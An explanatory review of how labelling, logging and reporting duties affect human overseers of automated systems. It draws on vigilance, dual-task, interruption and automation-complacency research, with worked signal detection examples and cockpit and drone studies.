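# Overseers with data collection duties: how labelling, logging and reporting affect the supervision of automated systems

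## What does it mean to give an overseer a second job?

Human oversight means assigning a person, called an overseer, to watch an automated system and step in when it goes wrong. Self-driving car companies put test drivers behind the wheel, social media companies employ people to check the decisions of automatic filters, and software firms have engineers supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. A critical event is anything the overseer must notice and act on in time, such as a pedestrian crossing in the dark or a command that would wipe a customer's database.

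Employers often want overseers to record a system's failures as well as respond to them. The overseer is already there when the system fails, so tagging the moment or filling in a form seems like little extra work. Labelling, logging, rating and reporting are data collection duties when they produce a record rather than an intervention. Engineers need such records to repair the system, but making them takes attention that the overseer may need for the next critical event. How bad this trade-off is depends on the duty, and much of the relevant evidence comes from people who watched dials and radar-like displays long before anyone supervised a language model.

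### Where the record enters the job

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the work into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring covers knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what they would probably lead to. Intervention covers the means to stop, override or change what the system does. The paper describes monitoring as a search for cues, pieces of information that count as evidence of a problem. An overseer may fail to notice a cue that is visible in good time, and one who notices it still has to judge what it means before intervening.

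*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of an overseer who monitors a patient's conversation with a mental health chatbot. Suppose the patient types something about not wanting to be here any more. The overseer has to notice the message, decide whether it signals danger or impatience with the chatbot, and then step in or get help. If the overseer must also rate each of the chatbot's replies for empathy, they may miss the message while looking at the rating scale. They may also misjudge it because they are thinking about the chatbot's tone instead of the patient's state, or intervene late because they have to leave the form first. The rating duty could conceivably help, though, by making the overseer read every reply.

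Work design includes how an employer combines tasks into one job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls work design an "overlooked but critical dimension" of AI oversight.

### Sorting the duties

Data collection duties differ in three ways that matter for safety. The overseer may make the record during the watch or after it, the record may concern the event being watched or something else, and the system may prompt for the record or the overseer may choose when to make it. The table uses made-up cases, including one with a red-teamer, a person who deliberately attacks an AI model to find out what makes it misbehave.

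| Overseer | Duty | When | About | Who picks the moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver | Tags the cause of each hard braking on a tablet as the car drives on | During the watch | The watched event | The system |
| Content reviewer | Picks a rule and a severity for each clip before the next one loads | During the watch | The watched event | The system |
| Red-teamer | Writes up successful attacks from the saved transcript | After the watch | The watched event | The overseer |
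| Supervisor of AI agents | Logs hours by client while the agents run | During the watch | Something else | The overseer |

Timing seems to be the property that matters most. The red-teamer writes when nothing is running, so writing cannot make them miss a critical event. The other three write while the system is live. Recording the same events they are watching for gives only limited protection, because by the time the test driver tags a hard braking, the car is already on the next stretch of road. Uber's safety drivers had a similar tagging job when one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

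If a prompt to record something follows odd behaviour by the system, it arrives just when the overseer has most reason to keep watching. The supervisor of agents can wait for a quiet spell before logging hours, provided they can recognise one in advance. All this is inferred from how the tasks are arranged, so we can't tell from it how large any loss would be.

### Mackworth's clock

The systematic study of watchkeeping began in the Second World War. British airborne radar observers patrolled the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, and they missed more of the blips on their screens as a watch wore on. They were well trained and had strong reasons to care, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Research Council. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was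 commissioned in 1943 to find out why they missed them.

Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory with a kind of clock. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white face, one equal step every second, and the observer had to report whenever it skipped a step. This happened on about one step in a hundred, according to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. The task is easy for a minute or two, but *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that over a two-hour watch, detection accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then continued to fall more slowly. Accuracy declined in a similar way in later experiments with other tasks, with at least half of the eventual loss in the first 15 minutes.

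Vigilance is the ability to keep detecting rare events over a long watch, and the vigilance decrement is the decline in detection as the watch goes on. A half-hour break brought Mackworth's observers back to their starting level. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of some 75 years of this research, that feedback on their performance also helped, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect.

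Mackworth also gave some observers a second job. One group watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Shalev reports that waiting for the call lowered performance overall, and that performance rose sharply when the message arrived. Another group also watched a second display, which showed an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone, where the observers should expect more signals. The extra display made no difference to their performance.

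One added task did harm and another did none, which is a reason not to assume that every second job is equally harmful. The telephone result has more than one possible explanation. Shalev describes the message as motivating, whereas Klein and Feltmate class the call with rest breaks, as an interruption that restores attention. Neither group had to record anything, and the clock was not an automated system that an observer might come to trust, so applying these results to someone who supervises software is an extrapolation.

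### Complacency, tiredness and the private phone

Overseers who trust an automated system that usually works may monitor it too little, a failure called automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both novices and experts, and simple practice did not remove it. The vigilance decrement can occur during any long watch for a rare signal, but complacency, on their account, occurs only when other tasks compete for attention. A data collection duty is such a task, because the overseer has to fill in the form, while the system will most likely work without help.

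An overseer can miss a critical event for reasons unrelated to data collection duties. The overseer may be tired, distracted by a private phone, or bored through underload, a state in which a task demands so little that attention drifts. These causes are easy to confuse after an accident, because an overseer who looks down at a work tablet and one who looks down at a television show have both stopped watching the road. But the first is doing what the employer asked. Discipline might stop the second from watching television, while the first will still have to use the tablet on the next shift.

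To separate the effect of the duty from that of fatigue, a study needs to compare similar people watching the same system for the same length of time, some with the duty and some without. Fatigue should increase during the watch and appear in both groups, so it is a poor explanation if the group with the duty does worse from the first minutes. This design can't fully separate the two effects, because the duty may itself tire people or relieve their boredom, which would make its effect grow or shrink with time. Plotting performance over the whole watch, rather than reporting a single average, would show that change.

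### Two ways to lose a detection

Suppose an employer makes the comparison and finds that the overseers' hit rate, the share of critical events detected, is 84 percent without a logging duty and 69 percent with it. The employer cannot tell what has gone wrong from the hit rate alone, and also needs the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that the overseers wrongly flag.

Signal detection theory combines the two rates. Each event gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Critical events give more on average, but the evidence varies, and the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. The overseer raises an alarm whenever the evidence passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. It expresses how well the overseer tells critical events from harmless ones. The criterion,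 written c, is the position of the threshold, or how much evidence the overseer requires before raising an alarm. The formulas are:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An overseer with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms therefore has a d' of about 2 and a c of 0, which means the threshold is halfway between the two averages. A fall in hits to 69 percent can then happen in two different ways.

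| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the duty | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| With the duty, sensitivity lost | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| With the duty, criterion stricter | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

In a shift with 10 critical events and 990 harmless ones, both overseers miss about three of the ten critical events once they have the duty, up from one or two before. But false alarms, initially about 158, rise to about 307 for one overseer and fall to about 69 for the strict one. A manager who reads only the alarm log could easily think that the strict overseer had improved. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises a related worry about AI decision support, with an example of two forensic analysts whose results look identical although their tools encourage different decision strategies.

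Lost sensitivity and a stricter criterion have different causes, so they need different remedies. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, sensitivity falls when signals are weak, events move fast or the task loads the memory. The remedy is a clearer display, a slower pace or less to keep in mind, which may mean taking the data collection duty away. Asking for more alarms instead would produce many false ones, since an overseer whose d' has dropped to 1 can get back to 84 percent hits only by flagging half of all harmless events. An overseer with a stricter criterion and a d' of 2 can return to the old figures by accepting weaker evidence. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) note in *Beyond detection rate* that the criterion depends on how common the targets are, what the instructions say and what the rewards are. A data collection duty could well affect the rewards. If every alarm requires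 a twenty-minute report, the overseer has a reason to hold back in doubtful cases, and a shorter report might help more than a better screen. This is a conjecture, but it would be easy to test.

Researchers still disagree about whether the ordinary vigilance decrement comes from observers becoming stricter about reporting a signal or less sensitive to it. According to Klein and Feltmate's history, a 1977 review by John Swets found that observers consistently become stricter over time, while their sensitivity often holds. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found a loss of sensitivity in the vast majority. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that much of this apparent loss could be an artefact of very low false alarm rates. Klein and Feltmate accept that the artefact is real but don't think it justifies rejecting sensitivity losses altogether, which seems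 right on the evidence they review.

The artefact matters to anyone measuring how much a duty impairs supervision, because good overseers raise few false alarms. An overseer might flag 1 harmless event in 100. If they adopted a stricter criterion with no change in sensitivity, and their hits fell from 84 to 69 percent, their false alarms would also fall, to about 1 in 400. A few hundred events would be too few to tell those two false alarm rates apart reliably, and if the measured rate stayed at 1 in 100, the drop in hits would be mistaken for lost sensitivity.

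A third possibility, which may be the most likely for an overseer with a form to fill in, is that the person is not looking part of the time. Klein and Feltmate point out that such periods produce neither hits nor false alarms, and that in the figures they resemble a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. If the overseer with 84 percent hits and 16 percent false alarms looks away for 18 percent of the events and flags none of them, hits fall to 69 percent and false alarms to 13 percent. The formulas then give a d' of about 1.6 and a c of about 0.3, although nothing has changed in how the overseer sees or decides while watching. Neither a sharper display nor a lower threshold would have helped with the events that occurred while the overseer was looking away.

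## How does making a record cause a person to miss something?

Suppose someone in an office supervises a delivery robot through its camera. The robot brakes hard at a kerb, and a form opens beside the video. The overseer has to pick one of eight causes, type a sentence about what happened and go back to watching, which might take fifteen seconds. During that time the overseer can miss the next critical event in several ways. Psychologists have studied most of these separately, usually with students at computers who weren't supervising an automated system or keeping a log, so applying their results to the overseer takes some extrapolation.

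### Looking away

An overseer who is reading the form has looked away from the video but can still see some of it. *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (Wickens, 2008) distinguishes focal from ambient vision. Focal vision works mainly at the centre of gaze and lets a person read text and recognise objects. Ambient vision covers the whole visual field and picks up orientation and movement, which lets a driver stay in lane while glancing at the dashboard.

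Wickens describes a simulator experiment in which people drove on roads of three levels of difficulty while doing an extra task. They either heard the task or saw it on a display, which was near their line of sight or lower down. A model of how much the tasks competed accounted for 98 percent of the variation in how much the extra task impaired responses to unexpected hazards, though a close fit is easier to get with only nine conditions. The same model predicted lane keeping badly, partly because drivers could keep their lane with ambient vision and partly because they gave lane keeping priority over the extra task.

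If this carries over, the overseer filling in the form can see with peripheral vision that the robot is still rolling along the pavement, and may feel that they are supervising it well. But recognising that the shape at the kerb is a child takes focal vision, which is directed at the form. The number of events missed this way depends on how often the overseer makes entries, how long each entry takes and whether critical events tend to happen around the same time as entries.

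### Choosing a label

Even if the form were laid over the video so that the eyes hardly moved, the overseer would still have to decide which of the eight causes applies. *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews evidence that making one such decision delays the next. In a typical experiment, a person responds to one signal, for example by pressing a key to show whether a tone was high or low, and has to respond to a second signal that comes a moment later. The closer together the signals come, the longer the second response takes. When the gap is short, cutting it by a tenth of a second often adds nearly a tenth of a second to the second response time. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. It occurs even when one signal is a sound and the other a picture, or when people answer one by hand and the other by voice.

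Pashler argues that people can choose only one response at a time, and compares the mind to a bank with a single teller. If the first customer dawdles at the window, the next customer is delayed by the same amount. If the first customer leaves the window and then counts the money slowly, nobody else has to wait. The second customer can also fill in a deposit slip slowly while queuing without being delayed.

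Reaction times follow the same pattern. When people had to answer the first signal with three key presses instead of one, they took about 489 milliseconds longer to finish, but their spoken answer to the second signal came only 64 milliseconds later. Most of the extra time spent pressing keys therefore didn't delay the second answer. In another experiment, scrambling the match between shapes and keys made the second response harder to choose and slowed it by about 60 milliseconds, however short the gap between the signals. Dimming the second signal, which made it take longer to see, made less difference at short gaps, because the person had to wait before choosing the second response anyway.

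Choosing takes longer when there are more options, so a form with eight causes should delay the next decision more than a form with two. Retrieving something from memory, such as what category six means, also has to wait until any other decision is finished. The delays in these experiments are typically a few hundred milliseconds. In 0.3 seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about four metres, which can matter, while a robot at walking pace covers less than half a metre. But a real entry involves several choices, about cause, severity and wording, and each could delay a decision to intervene.

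Simple seeing seems to continue while a person chooses a label. In one of the experiments that Pashler reviews, people responded to a tone while searching a briefly flashed display for a green T among green Os and red Ts. They found the T almost as often when the two tasks overlapped as when they were well separated in time. Harder visual judgements, such as comparing the widths of two nearly identical boxes, had to wait. An overseer who kept watching the video while choosing a label would therefore probably see a pedestrian in the robot's path, but decide late what to do. The overseer might not recognise a slight drift towards the road until after choosing the label.

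Practising an emergency response may not help much. In *Central interference in driving*, forty students followed a car in a simulator and braked when its brake lights came on. They also reported, by hand or by voice, how many times a light or sound had occurred. The sooner the brake lights followed that signal, the longer the students took to brake, even though braking is a very familiar response.

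Typing itself adds a delay. When people are responding to one signal with a series of key presses and a second signal arrives, they almost always finish the series before responding to the second with their other hand or a foot. An overseer partway through a word may well finish it before pressing the stop button.

People also respond more slowly when they have to be ready for two tasks instead of one. Pashler notes that both responses are slower, even with a long gap between the signals. So the overseer might react a little late even when there is nothing to log. This would fit with Mackworth's observers, who did worse at watching the clock while they waited for a telephone call.

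Some researchers doubt that the bottleneck is built into the mind. *A computational theory of executive cognitive processes and multiple-task performance* (1997) presents a computer model called EPIC, in which people can apply two sets of rules at once. The model reproduces the reaction times from refractory period experiments well. People in those experiments are usually told to answer the first signal as fast as they can, so they could be holding back the second answer by choice. Pashler tested this by asking people to give the two tasks equal weight. If they could work on both together, both answers should have come somewhat late. Most instead did one task and then the other, and the rest gave their two answers together in a fixed rhythm. This favours a real bottleneck, at least for tasks with modest practice, but doesn't show whether it remains after someone has filled in the same form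 thousands of times.

### Holding the details

An overseer can keep watching and write the entry a few minutes later, but until then has to remember what happened. Epling, Edgar and colleagues (2019), in *Is Semantic Vigilance Impaired by Narrative Memory Demands?*, measured how keeping a story in mind affects performance on a monitoring task. Thirty-five students watched words flash up for a quarter of a second each, 48 a minute for five minutes, and pressed the space bar whenever a word named a living thing, as one in five did. In one condition they also listened to a story about people caught in a building fire, knowing they would have to answer 24 true-or-false questions about it. In the other they heard a similar recording that had been cut up and shuffled into nonsense.

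The students detected 65.9 percent of the living words without the story and 61.6 percent with it, or about two more misses out of 48. Their false alarm rate stayed close to 4 percent. When calculated from these averages, sensitivity (d') falls from about 2.2 to 2.0 and the criterion (c) barely changes, so the students seem to have become slightly worse at telling the words apart but no more cautious. The evidence is fairly weak, because the drop in hits was only just statistically significant and the drop in Epling and colleagues' own measure of sensitivity narrowly missed significance. Detection didn't decline during the watch in either condition, but five minutes is very short for a vigilance experiment.

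The students' memory of the story suffered more clearly. On average, they answered 17.3 of the 24 questions correctly when they only listened and 15.3 when they were also watching. They also accepted 42 percent of the false statements as true, up from 32 percent. Asking overseers to report from memory could therefore worsen both their supervision and the record.

Remembering exact details may interfere with watching more than remembering the gist does. In an earlier experiment with the same watching task, people memorised a list of unrelated words instead of a story. Their hit rate fell by about 13 percent of its original level, compared with about 6 percent for the story. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.095), but it is in the expected direction, since a list needs constant rehearsal. Remembering a robot's number, the street and the exact time is more like memorising the list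 than the story.

*Working memory load and the vigilance decrement* (2011) reports a much larger experiment, in which 745 people looked for targets among letters and digits. Some also had to remember verbal or spatial material, while others did a matched task with nothing to remember. Both kinds of memory load made the vigilance decrement worse, meaning that people slowed down more and lost more sensitivity over time.

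The kind of detail a person has to remember may matter too. In another experiment, twelve young adults watched a small oval flash on one side of a screen every four seconds, and responded when it appeared at the farther of two distances from the centre. At the same time, they saw a series of pictures of a pair of wrenches and compared each picture with the one two before it, by position in one 20-minute session and by colour in the other. Their average sensitivity to the farther ovals was 0.80 in both sessions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But it declined over time only in the position session, even though they found colours harder to remember. People seem to get worse at judging position more quickly when they are also remembering positions.

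That experiment had twelve people and no session without a memory task, so it can't show how either load affects watching compared with no load. The experiment with 745 people can, and in it both loads made watching worse. Most likely, any memory load impairs watching, and a load similar to the watching task impairs it more. If so, an overseer who tracks robots on a map would do worst if they had to log where each one had stopped.

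An overseer who writes a record immediately has to look away from the robot, but one who waits has to remember the details while still watching. Changing when the record is written within a watch therefore only replaces one problem with the other. The overseer can avoid both only if the system itself saves the details, such as the video, the time and the robot's position.

### Picking up the watch again

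After saving the form, the overseer has to work out where they left off. The time this takes is called the resumption lag, which experimenters measure from the end of an interruption to the first action in the original task. In *Task Interruption*, Altmann and Trafton (2004) had 96 students play a game in which they assigned fuel and ammunition to tanks. Ten times in every twenty minutes, the computer switched them to a mock radar screen, where they classified objects as friendly or hostile for 30 to 45 seconds. The students took 3.8 seconds to make their first action after returning to the tanks, twice the usual 1.9 seconds between actions.

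They favour the explanation in *Memory for goals* (Altmann and Trafton, 2002). It treats a goal as an ordinary memory that fades when a person isn't using it, whereas psychologists had often assumed that the mind keeps unfinished goals in a special store, with the newest on top. On this account, the most active goal at a given moment directs behaviour, so a new goal has to become more active than the old ones. A goal that has faded to the level of the old ones comes back only with a cue, which is something the person linked to the goal before leaving the task and meets again on returning.

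The overseer's suspended goal might be to check whether a cyclist comes out from behind a van. That goal fades while the overseer writes a sentence about the kerb. If the van is still in view afterwards, it may remind the overseer of the cyclist, but if the robot has turned a corner, there may be nothing to prompt the memory.

People can prepare for an interruption if they have warning. In the tank experiments, a signal warned students two to eight seconds before an interruption. Some could still see the game while they waited, and others saw a blank screen. Those who could see it resumed the game faster, but the difference was statistically reliable only with eight seconds' notice. A form that opens at the moment of a hard stop gives the overseer no such warning.

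Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008), in *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, studied shorter absences, closer to the time it takes to make a log entry. Twelve students programmed a simulated video recorder, and every few seconds the computer made them follow a moving aeroplane with the mouse instead. Their first action on returning took 1.548 seconds, compared with 0.949 seconds between actions without interruption. In a further experiment with interruptions of 3 to 58 seconds, this delay rose quickly at first as interruptions got longer, then levelled off. On the fitted curve, it is about 1.2 seconds after a 3-second interruption, 1.5 seconds after 13 seconds and 1.8 seconds after 58.

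One suggestion is that people who alternate between tasks should switch at least every 15 seconds. An overseer whose log entry takes 58 seconds would then write it in four parts and look up after each. The total lag in resuming the watch would rise from about 1.8 to about 6 seconds, because the overseer would resume it four times. But the longest stretch without an effective look at the video would fall from a minute to about 16 seconds, which probably matters more for catching a critical event in time.

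The tank game and the video recorder stayed as they were while the students were away. A robot keeps going, so its overseer also has to find out what has changed, and the measured lags may underestimate how long it takes to resume. They may overestimate it for a simple watch, since Mackworth's observers only had to look back at the pointer. Altmann and Trafton think their lag was large partly because tank game players had to keep so much in mind. Following an AI agent through a long piece of work is probably more like playing the tank game than watching Mackworth's clock.

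### Finding one thing and missing the next

Noticing an event can make the next one harder to see, even before the person starts to record the first. Psychologists demonstrate this by showing people a stream of letters in one place, at about ten a second, and asking them to look for two targets. People who report the first target correctly often miss the second if it follows about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds later. If they are told to ignore the first target, they usually see the second. This effect, called the attentional blink, therefore comes from processing the first target, not from a limit of eyesight. It also differs from the refractory period, because people can take as long as they like to answer, and they miss the second target rather than report it late.

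The attentional blink lasts half a second, a small part of the fifteen seconds an entry takes. It matters mainly when critical events come in quick succession, for example when a child is running after the dog that made the robot brake. A data collection duty might lengthen the blink by making the overseer examine the dog more closely than supervising the robot requires, but that is a guess, and overseers with no form to fill in would experience the blink too.

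A slower version occurs in radiology, where a radiologist who has found one abnormality on an X-ray is more likely to miss another on the same image. When researchers added artificial nodules to chest films that already contained a real abnormality, readers missed the real one more often. Researchers first called the effect satisfaction of search, on the theory that readers stop looking once they have found something. Later studies found that readers usually keep searching, so most researchers now prefer the neutral name subsequent search misses. Keeping the first finding in mind may take up memory needed for the rest of the search, or the finding may lead the reader to look for more of the same kind.

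If the second explanation is right, the categories on a form could influence what an overseer looks for. An overseer who has just logged an obstacle might go back to the video looking for obstacles, and overlook a robot whose wheel is coming loose. This is a fairly big extrapolation, because an X-ray stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants, while live video moves on. The idea would be simple to test with recorded footage.

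### Typing the note or speaking it

Whether overseers would miss less by dictating their notes instead of typing them depends on what note-taking and monitoring compete for. On the old single-channel theory, a person attends to one task at a time, so dictating a note interrupts monitoring as much as typing for the same length of time. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people have a single pool of mental effort, which they can divide between tasks. If so, only the difficulty of making the note matters. In Wickens's multiple resource model, people have several pools, so the interference also depends on whether note-taking and monitoring draw on the same ones.

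The model sorts resources along four dimensions. The stage of processing is either perceiving and thinking, or choosing and carrying out an action. The code is spatial or verbal, and the modality is visual or auditory. Within vision, the channel is focal or ambient.

Wickens turns this into a sum. Each task gets a demand score of 0 if it is automatic, 1 if easy and 2 if difficult. The pair then gets one conflict point for each dimension on which both tasks use the same level. Demand and conflict can each reach 4, so the total runs from 0 to 8.

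Suppose watching the robot's video is a difficult task and recording a short note is an easy one. Both involve perceiving and thinking, since the overseer has to work out what to record, and this adds a conflict point whether the note is typed or spoken. The video is mainly spatial and the note is verbal, so their codes don't conflict. Typing on a form uses focal vision, unlike speaking.

| | Typed note | Spoken note |
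|---|---|---|
| Demand of watching | 2 | 2 |
| Demand of the note | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict: stage | 1 | 1 |
| Conflict: code | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict: modality | 1 | 0 |
| Conflict: visual channel | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

Speaking scores better than typing, but the result depends a good deal on how the tasks are scored. If the overseer were reading an AI agent's messages instead of watching a video, both tasks would be verbal, and the totals would rise to 7 for typing and 5 for speaking. A touch-typist who watched the video and never looked at the form would score 4, the same as someone speaking, although the evidence on runs of key presses suggests that the typist would be slower to hit the stop button.

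The totals only rank arrangements, so a score of 6 does not mean 50% more misses than a score of 4. Wickens stresses that designers can't use the model to determine whether performance will be acceptable. The total also doesn't show which task will suffer, because that depends on how people divide their attention, which they often do badly. Wickens gives the example of drivers talking on the telephone, who drive less safely even though talking doesn't require them to look away from the road.

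The main evidence against a single pool is what Wickens calls difficulty insensitivity. In a review of more than 50 experiments, he found cases in which making one task harder did not affect performance on the other, provided that the two used different resources. Spare effort could explain those cases even if there were a single pool, but it doesn't explain why, in the wrench experiment, remembering positions made monitoring deteriorate while the harder task of remembering colours did not. However, verbal and spatial loads both worsened the decrement in the experiment with 745 people, which suggests that all tasks compete partly for a common resource.

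The refractory period is the best evidence for a single channel, because it persists even when the two tasks use different senses and one is answered by hand and the other by voice. But people can search visually while choosing a response, so not every stage of processing can depend on a single channel. Wickens treats the bottleneck as a special case of multiple resources, in which choosing a response draws on a resource so limited that one task has to wait. This account seems to fit the results best. It implies that dictation would help most when the overseer plainly describes what they are looking at, and least when a form requires them to choose between fine-grained causes, because that choice occupies the bottleneck whether they type it or say it aloud.

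## How much do people miss when they monitor automation alongside other tasks?

Most of the evidence comes from simulated cockpits. Experimenters put several flight tasks on one screen, automate one of them and make the automation fail at scheduled times. The participants' other work is mostly flying, so applying the results to logging requires extrapolation. But unlike Mackworth's clock, these experiments involve automation that people could come to trust.

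### Watching the gauges, with and without flying

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with a total of 40 participants. In four half-hour sessions, people used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, managed an aircraft's fuel, and supervised a computer that monitored gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail about what seems to be one of these experiments, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

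Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges shifted from the middle. The computer usually detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, a green light marked OK stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault cleared by itself. For some participants the computer missed the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either two or seven, and for the others it alternated between two and seven.

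When the computer's reliability alternated, participants caught more than 80 percent of its misses after the fourth block, while detection stayed low among participants for whom reliability was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected the failures very efficiently, whether or not the computer's reliability was constant.

Workload alone can't explain the misses. During practice, both groups detected faults well while doing all three tasks by hand. People missed many faults only when they were busy and a computer was also doing most of the monitoring with constant reliability. Parasuraman and his co-authors suggest that people judge the automation's reliability early and have no reason to revise that judgment if the reliability never changes. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped detecting faults altogether. The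 constant-reliability group then improved, but still did worse than the other group.

The instructions probably widened the gap between people who flew and people who only watched. The experimenters told people to focus on the tracking and the fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges, although people also had to catch whatever the computer missed. An employer gives much the same instruction by telling overseers that the system is reliable and that they should use the quiet time to complete their forms.

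### Two aircraft and a report to make

An experiment with simulated drones comes closer to a data collection duty, because the pilots had to report what they found. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, tested 36 student pilots, all with at least a private licence. Each pilot flew one mission with a single drone and another with two drones, shown on separate monitors.

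Each mission had ten legs of five to eight minutes. On each leg, the pilot searched the video for one camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges for a failure, which happened at most once per leg. At the end of the leg, the pilot circled a building, zoomed in and answered a question aloud, such as how many tanks stood beside it and on which side. The pilot reported on the bunker in the same way. After noticing a gauge failure, the pilot pressed a button, identified the gauge and typed in the aircraft's coordinates, which is very similar to making a log entry.

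Pilots who flew a single aircraft by hand took about 11 seconds to make this entry, about 19 seconds to inspect and report on a bunker, and about 29 seconds to do the same for a building. They therefore spent about a minute inspecting and reporting on a leg with all three.

A third of the pilots flew by hand with everything on screen, a third flew by hand but heard spoken instructions and an alarm for gauge failures, and a third had an autopilot. Each arrow in the table goes from the figure for one aircraft to the figure for two.

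| | By hand | By hand, with alarms | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge failures detected | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Time to detect them | 7.2 s → 10.9 s | 3.6 s → 3.9 s | 8.3 s → 11.2 s |
| Bunkers detected | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |
| Building reports correct | 86% → 92% | 86% → 78% | 89% → 88% |

The drop in bunkers found is the most reliable result. Some bunkers never came into view because the pilot had drifted off course. But pilots who flew by hand without alarms also found a smaller share of the bunkers that did appear on the video, 52 percent with two aircraft compared with 76 percent with one.

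The gauge results are weaker. With twelve pilots in each condition, the fall from 85 to 73 percent could easily be chance, and the fall from 93 to 83 percent with the autopilot only just reached significance. The extra 3.7 seconds that hand-flying pilots took to notice a failure is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.05. But that average covers only the failures that pilots noticed before the gauge reset itself after about 30 seconds, so it leaves out the longest delays. Wickens and colleagues gave no false alarm rates, so we can't tell whether the pilots lost sensitivity or became less willing to report a failure.

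The second aircraft made no reliable difference to how accurately pilots reported on buildings or how well they kept to their course. Wickens and colleagues think the pilots protected these tasks because they saw them as the point of the mission, and let their monitoring get worse. If overseers do the same, they could keep excellent logs after they have started to miss things, and an employer who judges them by those logs might not notice.

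These results don't isolate the effect of reporting, because the pilots made reports in every condition. Adding a second aircraft doubled the steering, searching and gauge monitoring as well as the reporting, and it put half of this work on a screen so far to the side that pilots usually had to turn their heads. An experiment that removed only the typed coordinates would have measured the effect of reporting alone.

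### A failure during the report

Wickens and colleagues timed some gauge failures to occur about five seconds after a pilot started to circle a target, when the pilot was busy inspecting it. In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, an audible alarm had helped pilots notice failures during easier work but not during these inspections. In the 2003 experiment, pilots with the alarm detected nearly every failure, whatever they were doing.

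According to Wickens and colleagues, the main difference was prize money, with $10 for the best pilot in each group of six and $5 for the second best. They infer that the earlier pilots had concentrated on the target by choice and could have responded. That's plausible, but the two experiments had different participants and too few failures of each kind for a proper statistical test. The result also concerns failures that set off an alarm, and when there was no alarm, the time pilots took to notice a failure differed by 3 to 11 seconds depending on what they were doing when it happened.

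When jobs on the two screens overlapped, pilots who flew by hand without alarms generally took longer than if they had done one job after the other, seemingly because switching back and forth took time. They lost less time with the alarm or the autopilot, and a pilot who heard the alarm could partly combine handling a gauge failure with an inspection on the other screen.

Wickens and colleagues also describe two studies in which people supervised several systems at once. In 1986, Moray and Rotenberg had participants monitor four simulated heating systems. When a second system failed 75 seconds after the first, people took much longer to detect the second failure, apparently because they were still dealing with the earlier one. In the other study, Kerstholt and colleagues gave people a quick way to stabilise a faulty system so they could attend to another fault and come back later. Most people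 didn't use it, but a few used it very effectively.

Those participants were repairing faults, while an overseer filling in a form only has to describe one, and describing a fault should be easier to abandon. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a "finish later" button would solve the problem, because overseers might complete the entry anyway.

### Counting words, matching letters and remembering faults

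In a few experiments, the added task was more like clerical work than flying. Phillips and Madhavan, in *Effects of Secondary Task Modality and Processing Code on Automation Trust*, asked 81 undergraduates to screen X-ray images of luggage for knives. Each image appeared for three seconds, and one bag in five contained a knife. An automated aid displayed text indicating whether it had detected a knife, and it was right 70 percent of the time. In one of two blocks of 200 bags, the students also counted how often a particular word, sound or symbol occurred in a song or a passage of text.

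Phillips and Madhavan measured how often the students agreed with the aid, but did not report how many knives they missed. Three of the four counting tasks made students agree more often when the aid announced a knife. For example, agreement rose from 66 to 68 percent among students who counted a symbol in a text, and from 58 to 65 percent among those who counted a word. It fell from 74 to 70 percent among students who listened for a sung word. The difference between the tasks was on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Agreement with the aid's "no knife" messages changed by less than four percentage points in every group.

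It's hard to work out from these figures how many knives the students missed. Suppose the aid was right equally often about bags with and without knives. In a block with 40 knives, it would warn about 28 of them and raise 48 false alarms, so a student who agreed with every warning would mostly be stopping harmless bags. The dangerous mistake would be to trust the aid about the 12 knives it missed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey describe automation bias, which covers both acting on wrong advice and failing to act when the aid gives no warning, and conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent it. The luggage experiment doesn't show whether a counting duty makes it worse.

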